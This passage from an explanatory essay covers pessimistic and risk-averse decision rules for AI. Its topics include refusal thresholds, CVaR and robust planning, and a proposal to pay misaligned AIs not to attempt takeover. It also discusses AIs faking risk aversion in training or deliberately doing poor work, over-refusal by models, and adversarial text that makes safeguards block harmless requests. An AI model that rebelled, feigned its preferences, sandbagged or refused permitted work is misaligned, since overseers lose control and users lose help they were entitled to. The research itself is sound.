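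This approach is close to pessimism about the user's intent. If even the worst plausible user could do no harm with the information in a response, the model can give it without estimating how likely the user is to mean harm. The protection depends on the policy and on the grader that applies it. If the grader misses a dangerous detail, training will reward the model for including it, which is the problem of optimising an imperfect reward.

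OpenAI reports that training models to give safe completions made them both safer and more helpful than training them to refuse, especially on requests with both legitimate and harmful uses. Users may also prefer safe completions. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, cite studies in which people found brief denials more frustrating than informative responses, and rated unexplained refusals below answers that gave safe general information but withheld dangerous details.

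Li and colleagues also examined how 16 models responded to 200 harmful prompts. When refusing, most of the models usually gave ethical reasons that blamed the user, rather than citing a company rule or a lack of ability. Someone with an innocent question may take such a refusal as an accusation. If a mistaken refusal does damage R in addition to losing the benefit B, the threshold becomes (B + R)/(B + R + H). With B = R = 1 and H = 99, it rises from 1% to about 2%. Offering a safe alternative can lower R and recover part of B. Falling back to an older model, as with Fable 5, can do the same if the older model is able to do the task.

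## Risk aversion when the odds are known

A risk-averse agent can be cautious even when it knows every probability exactly, because it gives its worst outcomes extra weight.

### The average of the worst outcomes

One common measure for a risk-averse system to maximise is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average return over a chosen share of the worst outcomes. Suppose two policies each have ten equally likely returns:

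| | Possible returns | Average | Worst 20% | Worst 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 0, 2, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10, 11, 12 | 7.0 | 1 | 0 |
| Policy B | 5, 5, 5, 5, 6, 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 | 5.6 | 5 | 5 |

At the 20% level, A's CVaR is the average of 0 and 2, so the agent picks B. At the 100% level, CVaR is the ordinary average, and the agent picks A. The agent switches from B to A at about 73%. At the 10% level, CVaR is the worst return, as in Heger's criterion.

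Researchers have also applied CVaR to language models. *Risk-Averse Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a model trained with CVaR earned a higher average reward on the least favourable prompts than any model it was compared with. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes training one model that can follow different CVaR levels, instead of a separate model for each.

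### The same rule as a worst case

CVaR at level q is also the lowest average return that an adversary could produce by changing the probabilities, if it can make no outcome more than 1/q times as likely. At the 20% level, it can make an outcome at most five times as likely. For policy A, the adversary would raise the probabilities of 0 and 2 from 10% to 50% each, which again gives an average of 1. A risk-averse agent that uses this level and is sure of its odds therefore makes the same choices as a pessimistic agent that thinks any of those odds could be up to five times too low.

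Chow, Tamar and colleagues proved in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* (2015) that this equivalence also holds for tasks with many steps. A single limit on the adversary applies to the whole run, so the factors by which it raises the probabilities along any path can multiply to at most 1/q.

Robust Markov decision processes start from doubt about the model instead. For each state and action, the designer supplies a set of possible probabilities for the next state. The agent scores a state by

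the maximum over actions of the minimum over that set of (reward + discounted average score of the next state).

Iyengar (2002), in *Robust dynamic programming*, proved that an agent can still plan by working backward if the sets are rectangular, meaning the adversary's choice for one state and action doesn't restrict its choice for any other. Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005), in *Robust control of Markov decision processes with uncertain transition matrices*, were concerned that small errors in estimated probabilities can greatly change the best policy. They showed that a variant of ordinary dynamic programming solves the robust problem.

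Rectangular sets make planning easier, but the caution compounds at each step. Suppose a plant floods only if three pumps fail one after another, each with a probability of 10%, so the chance of a flood is 1 in 1,000. If the sets allow every failure probability to double, the worst case is 8 in 1,000. CVaR at the 50% level allows the probability of a whole run to at most double, so its worst case is 2 in 1,000.

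A drawback of the single budget is that the usual method of working backward fails for CVaR, as *On the Maximization of Long-Run Reward CVaR for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) notes. That method needs a score for each state that doesn't depend on how the agent got there. But if the agent has already earned a high return, its next steps may not affect the worst 20% of runs, while after a poor start the same steps matter a great deal. Chow and colleagues' algorithm handles this by tracking the remaining budget, and finds an approximate solution with a guaranteed limit on the error.

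### Constant absolute risk aversion

Under constant absolute risk aversion (CARA), an agent's utility from wealth w is

u(w) = 1 − e^(−aw),

where the coefficient a sets how strongly it dislikes risk. It values a gamble with payoff X at −(1/a) × ln(average of e^(−aX)), the sure amount that it considers equally good.

Suppose an agent with a risk-aversion coefficient of 0.01 per dollar is offered an even chance of $100 or nothing. If X is the payoff, the average of e^(−0.01X) is 0.5 × 0.368 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.684, so the gamble is worth −100 × ln 0.684, or about $38, to the agent. The agent would choose a sure $39 over the gamble, but not a sure $37.

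This is the same formula that Hahami and colleagues derived for uncertain reward models, with β equal to $100, but the spread here comes from a fair coin instead of doubt about the reward. An observer who sees only one choice may therefore be unable to tell pessimism from risk aversion. To tell them apart, the observer would have to see whether the agent became bolder as it gathered evidence about the odds.

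CARA has two properties that matter for safety. First, utility never exceeds 1, so a 50% chance of winning any prize, however large, is worth less than $70 to this agent. Second, extra wealth multiplies every e^(−aw) by the same number, which doesn't change how the agent ranks gambles, so the agent doesn't take more risks as it gets richer.

### Paying an AI not to rebel

Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill build a proposal on these properties in Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026). They consider an AI whose goals differ from what its developers intended, and which could try to seize the world's resources. If it maximises its average resources and expects a 50% chance of success, it will cooperate only if offered more than half of them. They suggest training AIs to have steeply diminishing utility for resources, and then paying them to cooperate.

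Suppose that a failed rebellion leaves the AI with nothing and that it expects humans to keep their promise with probability p. If rebellion succeeds with probability s, the smallest payment that makes cooperation better is

(1/a) × ln(p/(p − s)).

With a coefficient of 0.01, s = 50% and p = 51%, the required payment is about $394, no matter how much a successful rebellion would bring. If the AI discounts future money at 10% a year, a wage of about 10 cents a day is enough. At p = 90%, the required payment falls to $81. When p is no higher than s, no payment is enough.

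The coefficient doesn't have to be exact. At a millionth per dollar, the AI would be almost indifferent between a sure $1,000 and a 50% chance of $2,001, but about $3.94 million would still buy its cooperation in the first example. A coefficient that is too high can make the AI prefer a small theft that is likely to succeed. Suppose it could either steal $10 with a 99% chance of success or cooperate for a 51% chance of $394. It would cooperate with a coefficient of 0.01 but steal with a coefficient of 0.1.

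An AI that is cautious with its own money can still take risks with other people's. Thornley and MacAskill point out that hedge funds design bonuses so that traders who are careful with their own wealth will still take risks with the fund's. Payment could also discourage an AI from deliberately doing poor work. An AI with a risk-aversion coefficient of 0.01 would do a safety task for $1.99, even if the task would cut its chance of a successful rebellion from 50% to 49%.

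### Does the payment reach what the AI cares about?

Thornley and MacAskill recommend using real resources, such as money or computing time, both to train an AI to be risk-averse and to pay it, because these resources are useful for almost any goal. Making an AI risk-averse about points in a score that its developers control would be cheaper, but the AI might care about both points and paperclips. If it wanted as many paperclips as possible, caution about points would give it no reason to avoid a risky attempt to seize steel and factories.

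They conjecture that this would also change the AI's goals. An AI can't be risk-averse about dollars if it wants to maximise its average number of paperclips, knows how many paperclips each dollar buys and acts sensibly on that knowledge. Training it to be risk-averse therefore has to break one of these three conditions. False beliefs or irrational choices would hurt the AI's performance on its other tasks, so they expect its goals to change. They acknowledge that the AI could instead keep its goals and pretend to be risk-averse during training.

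If each copy of a model cares only about its own money, developers have to pay every copy. This is affordable at 10 cents a day, and Thornley and MacAskill recommend it regardless.

### Will the AI expect to be paid?

An AI has reason to doubt an offer of payment, because developers control almost everything it sees, people will probably make fake offers in tests, and a promise to pay in ten years may not be kept if society changes greatly. The small sums help, because a company can pay them routinely and build a record of keeping its word. Thornley and MacAskill also suggest public commitments, a communication channel reserved for honest offers, and a charitable trust with a legal duty to pay.

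Risk aversion does not deter an AI that is almost certain its takeover would succeed. *Risk-averse AIs* argues that earlier, weaker AIs could accept payment to reveal their real goals or do research that makes later ones safe. A commenter on the paper's EA Forum version objects that cautious AIs might do nothing, or keep taking deals, until a later takeover. A commenter on the LessWrong version adds that people would take a failed takeover more seriously than complicated laboratory evidence from an AI that had made a deal. Replying to a similar objection, Forethought argues that an AI paid to provide compelling evidence would give much the same warning without the damage. The evidence would have to convince people who have not seen an attack.

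### When cooperation looks dangerous

The CARA curve is nearly flat for large gains but falls steeply for losses. With a coefficient of 0.01, an outcome equivalent to losing $2,000 has a utility of about −485 million, while no gain is worth more than 1. The agent would rather keep what it has than accept a one-in-100-million chance of that loss, however large the possible gain. But if the agent thinks the world is heading for a catastrophe that it could prevent by taking control, it may no longer see cooperation as safe.

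Thornley and MacAskill answer that payment can make a catastrophe less bad for the AI. In their example, the chance of catastrophe is 20% if the AI cooperates and 10% if it rebels, because a successful rebellion would prevent it. But cooperation also brings a 51% chance of $394, which the AI can spend on its goals. Under the AI's utility curve, receiving this payment makes a catastrophe about 51 times less bad. If the AI cooperates, the chance of a catastrophe with no payment is 9.8%, and it narrowly prefers to cooperate.

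The answer works only if money helps in the situation the AI fears. If the money arrived too late, or couldn't buy anything that mattered to the AI, the AI would compare 20% against 10% and rebel.

The same difficulty affects ordinary instructions. If the AI is 90% sure it could spend its payment even in a catastrophe, it will accept an instruction that makes catastrophe up to about ten times as likely. It would have to be 99.9% sure to accept a thousandfold increase, and an instruction could easily raise a very small risk by that much. Thornley and MacAskill acknowledge that this problem isn't completely solved, and they advise against combining CARA with the goal of maximising human welfare. An AI with both might try to drive humanity extinct to rule out a small chance of something even worse.

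### Would the AI reason its way out?

Preferring a 51% chance of $394 to a 50% chance of the universe looks foolish, so a clever AI might abandon the preference. But a CARA agent would not be persuaded by a standard argument against risk aversion, that gambles average out when an agent faces many of them, because it values a set of independent gambles at the sum of their separate values. A hundred independent gambles, each with a 50% chance of paying $100, are worth about $3,800 in total to this agent, so it would rather have a sure $4,000. The gambles would pay $5,000 on average, and less than $4,000 under 2% of the time.

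Thornley and MacAskill expect the preference to be stable because it is consistent and offers no obvious way to trick the agent out of its money. The example also shows how much average return the agent gives up when it repeats a good bet.

### How current models handle risk

Models don't reliably become risk-averse without being trained for it. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) had models choose between a sure 5 to 15 tokens and an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing. GPT-4.1 was indifferent between the gamble and a sure 7.57 tokens, while GPT-5.6 was indifferent at 9.49, which the study counts as risk-neutral. The study attributes the trend toward risk neutrality to newer models calculating expected value more often. Claude Opus 5 was an exception, as it was more risk-averse and its answers were less stable. Claude Opus 5.5 was so cautious that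 it often refused to choose.

Safety training may have the opposite effect. Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025), in *AI as Decision-Maker*, studied 50 language models and found that training for harmlessness, helpfulness and honesty made them more risk-averse. But a general reluctance to gamble isn't the calibrated preference that the payment proposal requires. Mikaelson and colleagues also caution that a model's answers about lotteries may not predict what it does as an agent.

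### Training on small stakes

Developers can't train an AI on real chances to take over the world, so risk aversion learned from small gambles has to carry over to enormous ones. Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* by training Qwen3-8B on gambles with prizes of up to $100 and then describing prizes many orders of magnitude larger. The model could "cooperate" for a better chance of a modest payoff or "rebel" for a smaller chance of a vast one.

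| Training method | Chose to cooperate |
|---|---|
| None | 2% |
| Worked examples of risk-averse choices | about 70% |
| Worked examples, some with options tied for best | about 70% |
| Pairs of better and worse answers | 52% |
| Adjusting the model's internal activations | 39% |

Zhang and colleagues found similar effects in smaller and larger Qwen models and in models from two other families. They conclude that the preference doesn't yet carry over consistently enough to be a reliable failsafe. Even with the best methods, the model chose rebellion about 30% of the time. At that rate, an AI that faced ten such choices would have a 97% chance of rebelling at least once, if its errors were independent. The choices were also hypothetical, and a model that answers a question cautiously might not act cautiously when it has a real opportunity to rebel.

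### Training a cautious character

*Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) describes the preference to the model instead of demonstrating it. The description is a constitution, a short list of first-person statements such as "I am risk-averse, not timid", and it specifies constant absolute risk aversion (CARA) with a coefficient of 0.01. A copy of the model with the constitution in its prompt acted as the teacher. The student answered 960 open-ended questions about decisions without the constitution, and training moved its probabilities closer to the teacher's. None of the questions gave a menu of options with numerical odds.

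They trained four models with 12 versions of the constitution and tested them on Zhang and colleagues' menus. They also tested the best version for each model in four new formats: a decision within a longer task, a choice made by calling a software tool, odds given only in words, and a budget to divide between a gamble and a safe option. The table shows how often each model made the choice that fits the target level of risk aversion. "Examples" means the best of three methods of training directly on the menus.

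| Model | Menus: untrained | Menus: character | Menus: examples | New formats: character | New formats: examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 44.3% | 53.7% | 69.1% | 89.5% | 56.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 18.7% | 39.3% | 43.3% | 95.0% | 49.6% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 9.7% | 85.6% | 65.6% | 77.2% | 85.0% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 13.8% | 90.5% | 88.6% | 75.0% | 82.9% |

Character training did better on the menus for the Gemma models and in the new formats for the Qwen models, so a good score in one format was a poor predictor of the score in the other. The comparison somewhat favours character training, because each of its scores is the best of 12 versions, while each example-based method was run only once.

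Gemma-4-31B scored highest on the menus but had not learned when to accept a risk. When asked to divide a budget, it put nothing into the gamble every time, although the target preference called for between 8% and 69%. It usually answered these questions in two tokens, without calculating anything. In a separate test where the gamble was always the right choice, it declined all 64 times, while the untrained model and the teacher accepted every time. Gemma-4-12B also declined about 40% of the good gambles.

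The preference carried over unevenly to other resources. Gemma-4-31B's best version made the target choice about GPU hours 81% of the time, up from 23%, but its choices about a user's money barely changed and those about saving lives didn't change. This scores as weak transfer on the benchmark. However, under the constitution the model should apply its caution only to its own resources, so a developer would want some of this difference.

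Training also made the models more likely to prefer a smaller reward now to a larger one later. Averaged over the 12 versions, the share of these choices rose from 33% to 72% in Qwen3.8-27B and from 7% to 26% in Gemma-4-31B. Some of the rise in the Qwen model may come from the training method, because training on an unrelated constitution about a mineral museum raised its share to 53%. The unrelated constitution caused no rise in Gemma-4-31B.

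An impatient AI would need a larger payment if it had to wait for it. Thornley and MacAskill suggest paying for alignment research only once people can judge its quality. If that takes five years and the AI discounts the future at 10% a year, the $394 grows to about $633. At 50% a year, it grows to about $3,000.

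## When every action has a plausible disaster

A pessimistic rule can choose between actions only if at least one has an acceptable worst case. Both the hypothesis set and the situation determine whether any action meets this condition.

### How a larger set removes every option

Suppose a program that controls a town's water plant receives an odd sensor reading. It can keep running at full output, cut to half output or shut down. The table lists the program's hypotheses in order of weight, with the value of each action under each hypothesis. A value of 0 means disaster. The last column shows the pessimistic choice when the set contains that row's hypothesis and all those above it.

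| Hypothesis | Weight | Full output | Half output | Shut down | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The sensor is faulty | 0.70 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.4 | Full output |
| The main filter has failed | 0.20 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.4 | Half output |
| Both filters have failed | 0.07 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | Shut down |
| The town's reserve tank is empty | 0.03 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0 | None (all score 0) |

If the program considers only a faulty sensor, it picks full output, which has a 27% chance of causing a disaster. If it also considers the failed main filter, it picks half output, the action with the highest average value. Once it adds the failure of both filters, only a shutdown still scores above 0. Adding the empty tank, which has a weight of just 3%, brings the shutdown's score to 0 as well. Under Cohen and Hutter's procedure, thresholds of 0.6, 0.8, 0.95 and 0.99 would produce these four results.

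An action's minimum value can't rise as hypotheses are added, so an action that scores 0 can't score higher with a larger set. Under each hypothesis some action is worth at least 0.4, but the scores tie because each action has its own disaster. The rule treats a disaster with a 3% chance the same as one with a 27% chance. Cohen and Hutter's agent would defer to its mentor here. In the exploding-bandit test, the guardrail rejected almost every arm when its plausibility cutoff was near 0.

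Choosing at random can break the tie, because the rule averages the outcomes of a random choice within each hypothesis. If the program shuts down with probability 64% and otherwise runs at half output, its average value is at least 0.25 under all four hypotheses. But the town would still face a 36% chance of disaster if both filters had failed, and a 64% chance if the tank were empty. A fifth hypothesis, under which every action ends in disaster, would reduce this mixture's score to 0 too.

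The worlds that cause paralysis are the same kind as the zero-reward world in Cohen and Hutter's safety proof. Since the agent's history never repeats, every action brings about some event that has never happened before, even if it is only "the agent opened valve 3 on step 5,012". If a program can check for an event within the agent's limits, that event has its own zero-reward world, and only the threshold keeps most of these worlds out of the set. A threshold high enough to make the agent safe might therefore make it always defer, as Rohin Shah noted about Cohen and Hutter's design.

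### Why an agent may never test its fear

An agent that averages over its hypotheses can get stuck too. Leike and Hutter (2015) proved this for the ideal agent AIXI in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*. For any policy that a computer can run, such as doing nothing, they construct starting weights on AIXI's hypotheses that make AIXI follow the policy as long as it expects to earn more than some tiny amount by doing so. They call these weights a dogmatic prior.

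The construction adds a "hell" world to AIXI's ordinary mixture of worlds. The hell world behaves exactly like the mixture while the agent follows a chosen policy, but gives zero reward forever once the agent departs from it. A number ε sets the ordinary mixture's weight. With ε = 0.01, the mixture has about 1% of the weight and the hell world about 99%.

Suppose the agent expects the policy to earn 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. Departing from it would earn nothing in the hell world and at most 1 in the ordinary mixture, so the agent expects a departure to earn less than 0.01 on average. It therefore keeps to the policy, even if departing would actually earn the maximum reward forever.

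Experience doesn't correct the mistake. While the agent conforms, the hell world and the mixture assign the same probability to every observation, so the 99% never changes. One departure followed by any positive reward would disprove the hell world, but the agent expects to lose nearly all its future reward if it departs.

Such a prior can keep AIXI on any bandit arm with a positive average reward. When the task is predicting bits, it can keep AIXI on a policy that gets only a third of the bits right, which is worse than guessing. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adapts the proof to sets of worlds that don't contain the mixture by giving each world its own hell version.

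Pessimism makes this kind of paralysis much easier to produce. If the safe policy is worth 0.5, a hell world needs more than half the weight to guarantee that an averaging agent conforms. A pessimistic agent with a threshold of 0.999 keeps any hell world with more than 0.1% of the weight.

Leike and Hutter call dogmatic priors unnatural, but a natural prior is hard to define. Universal priors favour worlds with short programs, and a program's length depends on the programming language. With ε = 0.01, the language that produces the dogmatic prior lengthens the programs for ordinary worlds by only about seven bits. A designer could require a language that translates easily to and from some reference language, but would then have to justify the reference language.

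An agent can also stop testing an action even when it sees no risk of hell. Cohen, Catt and Hutter give an example in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*. A safe action always gives a reward of 0.5. A risky action either gives 0 forever, which has a starting weight of one half, or gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the risky action on the first step raises the agent's expected value from 0.5 to 0.59. But if the agent tries it at step 100 and gets 0, the probability that it will always give 0 rises to 99%. Another try is then worth at most 0.46, so the agent stays with the safe action and never finds out if the risky one starts giving 1 at step 500.

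Leike and Hutter point to one important exception. If the agent can get from any state to any other in every world it considers, none of those worlds contains a permanent hell. If it also plans further and further ahead as time passes, its performance approaches the best possible.

### The danger of testing everything

Forcing the agent to explore creates the opposite danger. An agent is asymptotically optimal if, in every computable world, the value of its policy eventually approaches the best value available from its current position. Cohen, Catt and Hutter prove that any event such an agent could cause, including its own destruction, either happens eventually or becomes permanently out of its reach. They call an agent incapacitated if it can no longer destroy itself, because an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose many other abilities to reach that point.

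The proof relies on the possibility of endless reward rather than the possibility of disaster. Suppose an agent has tried some plan nine times and keeps getting chances to try it again. Some computable world matches everything the agent has seen but gives the maximum reward forever after the tenth attempt. An agent that never made a tenth attempt would miss that reward, so it would not be asymptotically optimal. The same reasoning applies after every attempt, so an asymptotically optimal agent must keep trying the plan for as long as it gets the chance. If each attempt has a 1% chance of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving 500 attempts is below 0.7%.

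The theorem assumes that the true world offers no way to earn nearly the maximum reward forever, because an agent that found one could stop exploring. Even without this assumption, the theorem's conclusion holds for the three main agents known to be asymptotically optimal. Leike and Hutter note that one of the three, BayesExp, takes exploratory actions that it estimates are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous.

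Cohen, Catt and Hutter write that one of them wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he might be missing out. Given their theorem, they regard AIXI's tendency to stop exploring as reasonable. Their own agent, Mentee, leaves exploration to a mentor and defers more often when it expects to learn more. Its performance eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's. In a simple simulation with irreversible mistakes, it outperformed both a weak mentor and the existing asymptotically optimal agents.

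### When doing nothing is harmful

Cohen argues that an agent too cautious to act at least fails gracefully. This holds for systems with a safe resting state. A laboratory robot that does not start an experiment leaves everything as it was. A car in traffic has no such state, because stopping in a motorway lane, swerving and driving on can all cause a crash. Deferring to a human also takes time. At 100 km/h, a car travels about 280 metres in the ten seconds that a distracted passenger might need to take control.

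Some defaults are safe only for a while. A drone that hovers when it is uncertain will fall when its battery runs out.

Refusing to answer an urgent medical question can do similar harm. Suppose a parent asks a language model what to do about a child who has swallowed some pills. The refusal threshold B/(B + H) assumes that refusing has a value of 0. If the delay does damage D to someone with a genuine need, the threshold becomes (B + D)/(B + D + H). With B = 1 and H = 99, a D of 99 raises the threshold from 1% to about 50%. Sending the parent straight to a poison control centre may be better than either answering in full or refusing, but someone has to design that response in advance.

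### The precautionary principle

Regulators face the same difficulty. In its strong form, the precautionary principle calls for regulating any activity that poses a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and regulation is expensive. Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, objects that the principle gives no direction, because regulation and inaction also create risks. Requiring scientific plausibility doesn't solve the problem, because the risks on both sides can meet that standard. For example, strict drug testing protects patients from dangerous medicines but delays helpful ones, and a country that gives up nuclear power may burn more coal.

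Sunstein's most detailed case is a proposal to lower the US limit on arsenic in drinking water from 50 to 10 parts per billion. Estimates of the lives saved ranged from 5 to 112 a year, at a cost of more than $200 million. The expense could also push people toward private wells containing even more arsenic. He adds a disputed estimate that every $7.25 million of regulatory spending causes one death, perhaps because it makes people poorer. At that rate, the stricter limit would cause about 28 deaths a year, so a regulator who feared the worst would have grounds both to adopt it and to reject it.

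Sunstein argues that the principle seems to give guidance only because people overlook some of the risks. They notice possible losses more than forgone benefits and tend to assume that nature is benign. A program can be biased in the same way. If its hypotheses include many ways for action to cause harm but none for inaction, it will always choose to do nothing.

In *Maximin*, Sunstein (2020) calls the rule a terrible idea for regulation in general, because it is likely to reduce well-being. He finds it attractive in some circumstances, for example when the worst cases are very bad and not improbable. It may also make sense when nobody can assign probabilities to the outcomes. *Knightian Uncertainty in the Regulatory Context* suggests that some problems raised by artificial intelligence may be like this.

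Steel defends the principle in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, but agrees that a plausibility cutoff is not enough, since the side effects of a precaution may pass it too. He adds two requirements. A precaution must be consistent, meaning the version of the principle that justifies it does not also count against it. Among consistent precautions, regulators should prefer the less costly ones. He allows the required strength of evidence to vary, and rejects versions of the principle in which scientific uncertainty leads to paralysis.

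At the water plant, Steel's consistency requirement would mean lowering the threshold until the rule no longer counts against every action. At a threshold of 0.99, it counts against a shutdown as well as against running the plant, but at 0.95 it allows the shutdown. This result is sensitive to the weights. If the empty tank had a weight of 7% and the failure of both filters 3%, the same 0.95 threshold would select half output.

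Steel also discusses a narrower defence by the philosopher Stephen Gardiner, which applies maximin only when nobody knows the probabilities, the precaution sacrifices little and is certain to prevent catastrophe, and every alternative might be catastrophic. Steel objects that such cases are easy, because many other decision rules lead to the same choice. But the designer of a machine can sometimes make the case easy, for example by building in a reliable way to stop it safely that sacrifices little.

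### Ways out of paralysis

Demonstrations can show the agent that some actions are safe. If a mentor takes an action many times without harm, the agent can discard hypotheses under which it is always disastrous, but not those under which the disaster comes on a later use. Suppose the agent starts with half its weight on "always safe" and spreads the rest over disasters on the first use, the second use and so on, in the same declining proportions as in the risky-action example. After n safe uses, the remaining disaster hypotheses have a combined weight of 1/(n + 2). An agent with a threshold of 0.99 needs 99 demonstrations before it accepts the action, and one with a threshold of 0.9999999 needs about ten million.

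Cohen and Hutter's agent keeps models that eventually become accurate about the path it follows, but it learns little from this about actions that nobody takes. Under a dogmatic prior, for example, an agent that watches a mentor follow the policy learns nothing about departures from it. An operator could override the agent and force a departure, and a single positive reward would then disprove the hell world, but the operator would need to know which departures are safe.

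Another remedy is a prior that makes contrived disasters improbable, such as the wrath of Cohen's god who hates Tuesday ferry passengers. Such a prior usually halves a world's weight for every extra bit needed to describe it. If a world with this god takes 20 more bits to describe than an ordinary one, it gets about a millionth of the ordinary world's weight, and a moderate threshold can exclude it. But a real, unfamiliar danger may also take 20 extra bits to describe, and the same threshold would exclude that too.

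Cohen suggests limiting pessimism to named questions. The water plant's program could then assume the worst about the filters and average over the state of the tank, so a shutdown would score 0.38 and the other actions 0. If the designer named the tank instead, half output would win with 0.65. Naming both would bring back the tie. The remedy works by leaving some risks out of the worst-case test, which is close to the habit Sunstein criticises. It also gives up much of the protection against dangers that nobody thought to name, and that protection was Cohen and Hutter's original reason for pessimism.

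The designer could instead compare each action with a default. The program would subtract the default's value from the action's value under each hypothesis and score the action by the lowest result. The default always scores 0, so the program always has something to choose. It departs from the default only for an action that is better under every hypothesis. No action at the water plant meets that test, so the program would stay with whichever default the designer had picked.

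Minimax regret needs no default because it compares each action with the best action under each hypothesis. Full output could fall short by up to 0.7, half output by 0.4 and a shutdown by 0.8, so this rule selects half output. A hypothesis under which every action fails doesn't affect the choice, because no action would do better. But half output has a 7% chance of disaster, which maximin with a threshold of 0.95 would avoid.

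Cohen and Hutter's agent in effect uses its mentor as the default. Any comparison with a default depends on how good the default is. An agent whose default is to do nothing may do nothing in an emergency, and an agent whose default is current practice will keep taking the risks that people already take.

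## How others can exploit a cautious system

Hypotheses that rule out every action can arise by accident, but an outsider can also supply them on purpose. Someone who knows that a system acts on its worst plausible case can make a threat, plant text that sets off a false alarm, or release true information at a well-chosen moment.

### Threats and promises

Suppose an agent expects an outcome worth 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. A stranger demands resources worth 0.6 and says he will otherwise cause a disaster, worth 0. The agent thinks there is a 2% chance he means it.

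| | Bluff (98%) | Real threat (2%) | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 0.7 | 0 | 0.686 | 0 |
| Pay | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

An averaging agent would pay at most 0.014, the expected loss from refusing. A maximin agent that keeps both hypotheses pays 0.6. It would pay just as much if the chance were one in a billion, because it judges each option by its worst case, however improbable. If its set also contained a world in which paying led to disaster, both options would score 0, and the agent would have no reason to prefer either.

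Tiny probabilities can mislead an averaging agent too, as Bostrom illustrated in the dialogue *Pascal's mugging* (2009). An unarmed mugger asks Pascal for a wallet containing 10 livres, which Pascal values at one happy day. Promising to return more money doesn't work, because Pascal finds larger promises less believable. The mugger then claims magical powers that can grant any finite number of happy days. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger has these powers and will keep his word at 1 in 10 quadrillion. The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion happy days, so Pascal expects 100 days on average in exchange for one and hands over the wallet.

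A maximin agent would keep the wallet, because in its worst case the mugger delivers nothing. It would ignore any such promise but is still vulnerable to threats, like the one in Eliezer Yudkowsky's original version of the problem. *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem* argues that an agent can solve that version by committing in advance to ignore all blackmail, but this doesn't solve Bostrom's version, which uses a promise.

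The commitment would therefore cover the case where maximin is weak. But the designer would have to add it as a separate constraint, since maximin favours giving in once the threat is in the set of possibilities the agent considers. The agent would also have to tell threats from warnings, because an engineer who reports that a dam will fail unless the agent opens the gates describes the same payoffs as a blackmailer.

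### How far cutoffs and bounded utility help

A plausibility cutoff can remove an improbable threat, no matter how terrible it is. Because the cutoff depends only on plausibility, a mugger gains nothing by threatening something worse unless the new threat is also more believable.

But strong safety guarantees need a cutoff that lets in very implausible claims. For Cohen and Hutter's agent, protection against a disaster that takes 100 bits to describe requires 1 − β to be at most about 8 × 10⁻³⁵. An agent that cautious must still consider a threat that it gives a probability of 10⁻¹⁶.

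An outsider can also push a hypothesis over the cutoff by supplying evidence for it. In the earlier example of Bengio and colleagues' guardrail, an α of 0.1 excluded an alarming theory with a weight of 0.05, which left the estimated risk at 2%. Suppose someone plants a report that is three times as likely under that theory as under the others. The theory's weight rises to about 0.14, so the guardrail includes it and the estimate rises to 60%, while the weighted average rises only from 4.2% to 9.3%.

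Bounded utility protects an averaging agent. Bostrom's Pascal says his utility has no upper limit, which the mugger exploits. If utility lay between 0 and 1, a claim with a probability of 10⁻¹⁶ could change an option's expected utility by at most 10⁻¹⁶. The bound doesn't help a maximin agent, which still scores refusal at 0.

The limit also has to apply to losses, but it doesn't under constant absolute risk aversion. An agent with a coefficient of 0.01 per dollar would pay about $1,300 to remove a 1-in-10-quadrillion chance of losing $5,000.

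Robin Hanson suggested lowering the probability of a hypothesis in proportion to the number of people the agent could affect if it were true. According to Wikipedia's *Pascal's mugging*, Yudkowsky objected that this could penalise hypotheses that are probable enough to deserve attention. In *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Russell, 2022), a friend advises Pascal to allow for mistakes in his own estimates of expected utility, much as Smith and Winkler's remedy for the optimizer's curse does, and they discuss how much this would help.

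An agent that doesn't believe in magic can still be exploited. The mugger in *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* asks only for a pint of beer, and he argues from plausible facts about the long-term future and tiny but realistic chances that everyday actions affect it.

### Setting off false alarms

An attacker can deliberately make a language model's safeguards block harmless requests. Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2024), in *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword*, measured how often short added text made safeguards reject ordinary questions, programming tasks and maths problems. They tested three chat models and three versions of Llama Guard, a model that classifies conversations as safe or unsafe. The attacker had to get the text into a user's requests, for example by tampering with a saved template.

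The table shows the share of harmless requests rejected under comparable conditions. A dash means that the study reports no result.

| Model | Attacker can inspect the model | Attacker can only query it |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 96.3% | – |
| Llama Guard 2 | 97.2% | – |
| Llama Guard 3 | 98.8% | 85.1% |
| Vicuna | 99.9% | – |
| GPT-3.5 | – | 52.7% |
| GPT-4o | – | 15.5% |

Newer versions of Llama Guard were easier to trigger. Averaged over seven attack settings, the rejection rate rose from 75.5% for the first version to 89.5% for the second and 93.2% for the third. Zhang and colleagues conclude that developers had given too little attention to false alarms. Text developed against Llama Guard 3 made GPT-4o refuse only 0.7% of requests. The researchers suggest that GPT-4o's stronger reasoning explains this, but they didn't test it. All these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the rates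 may not hold for current systems.

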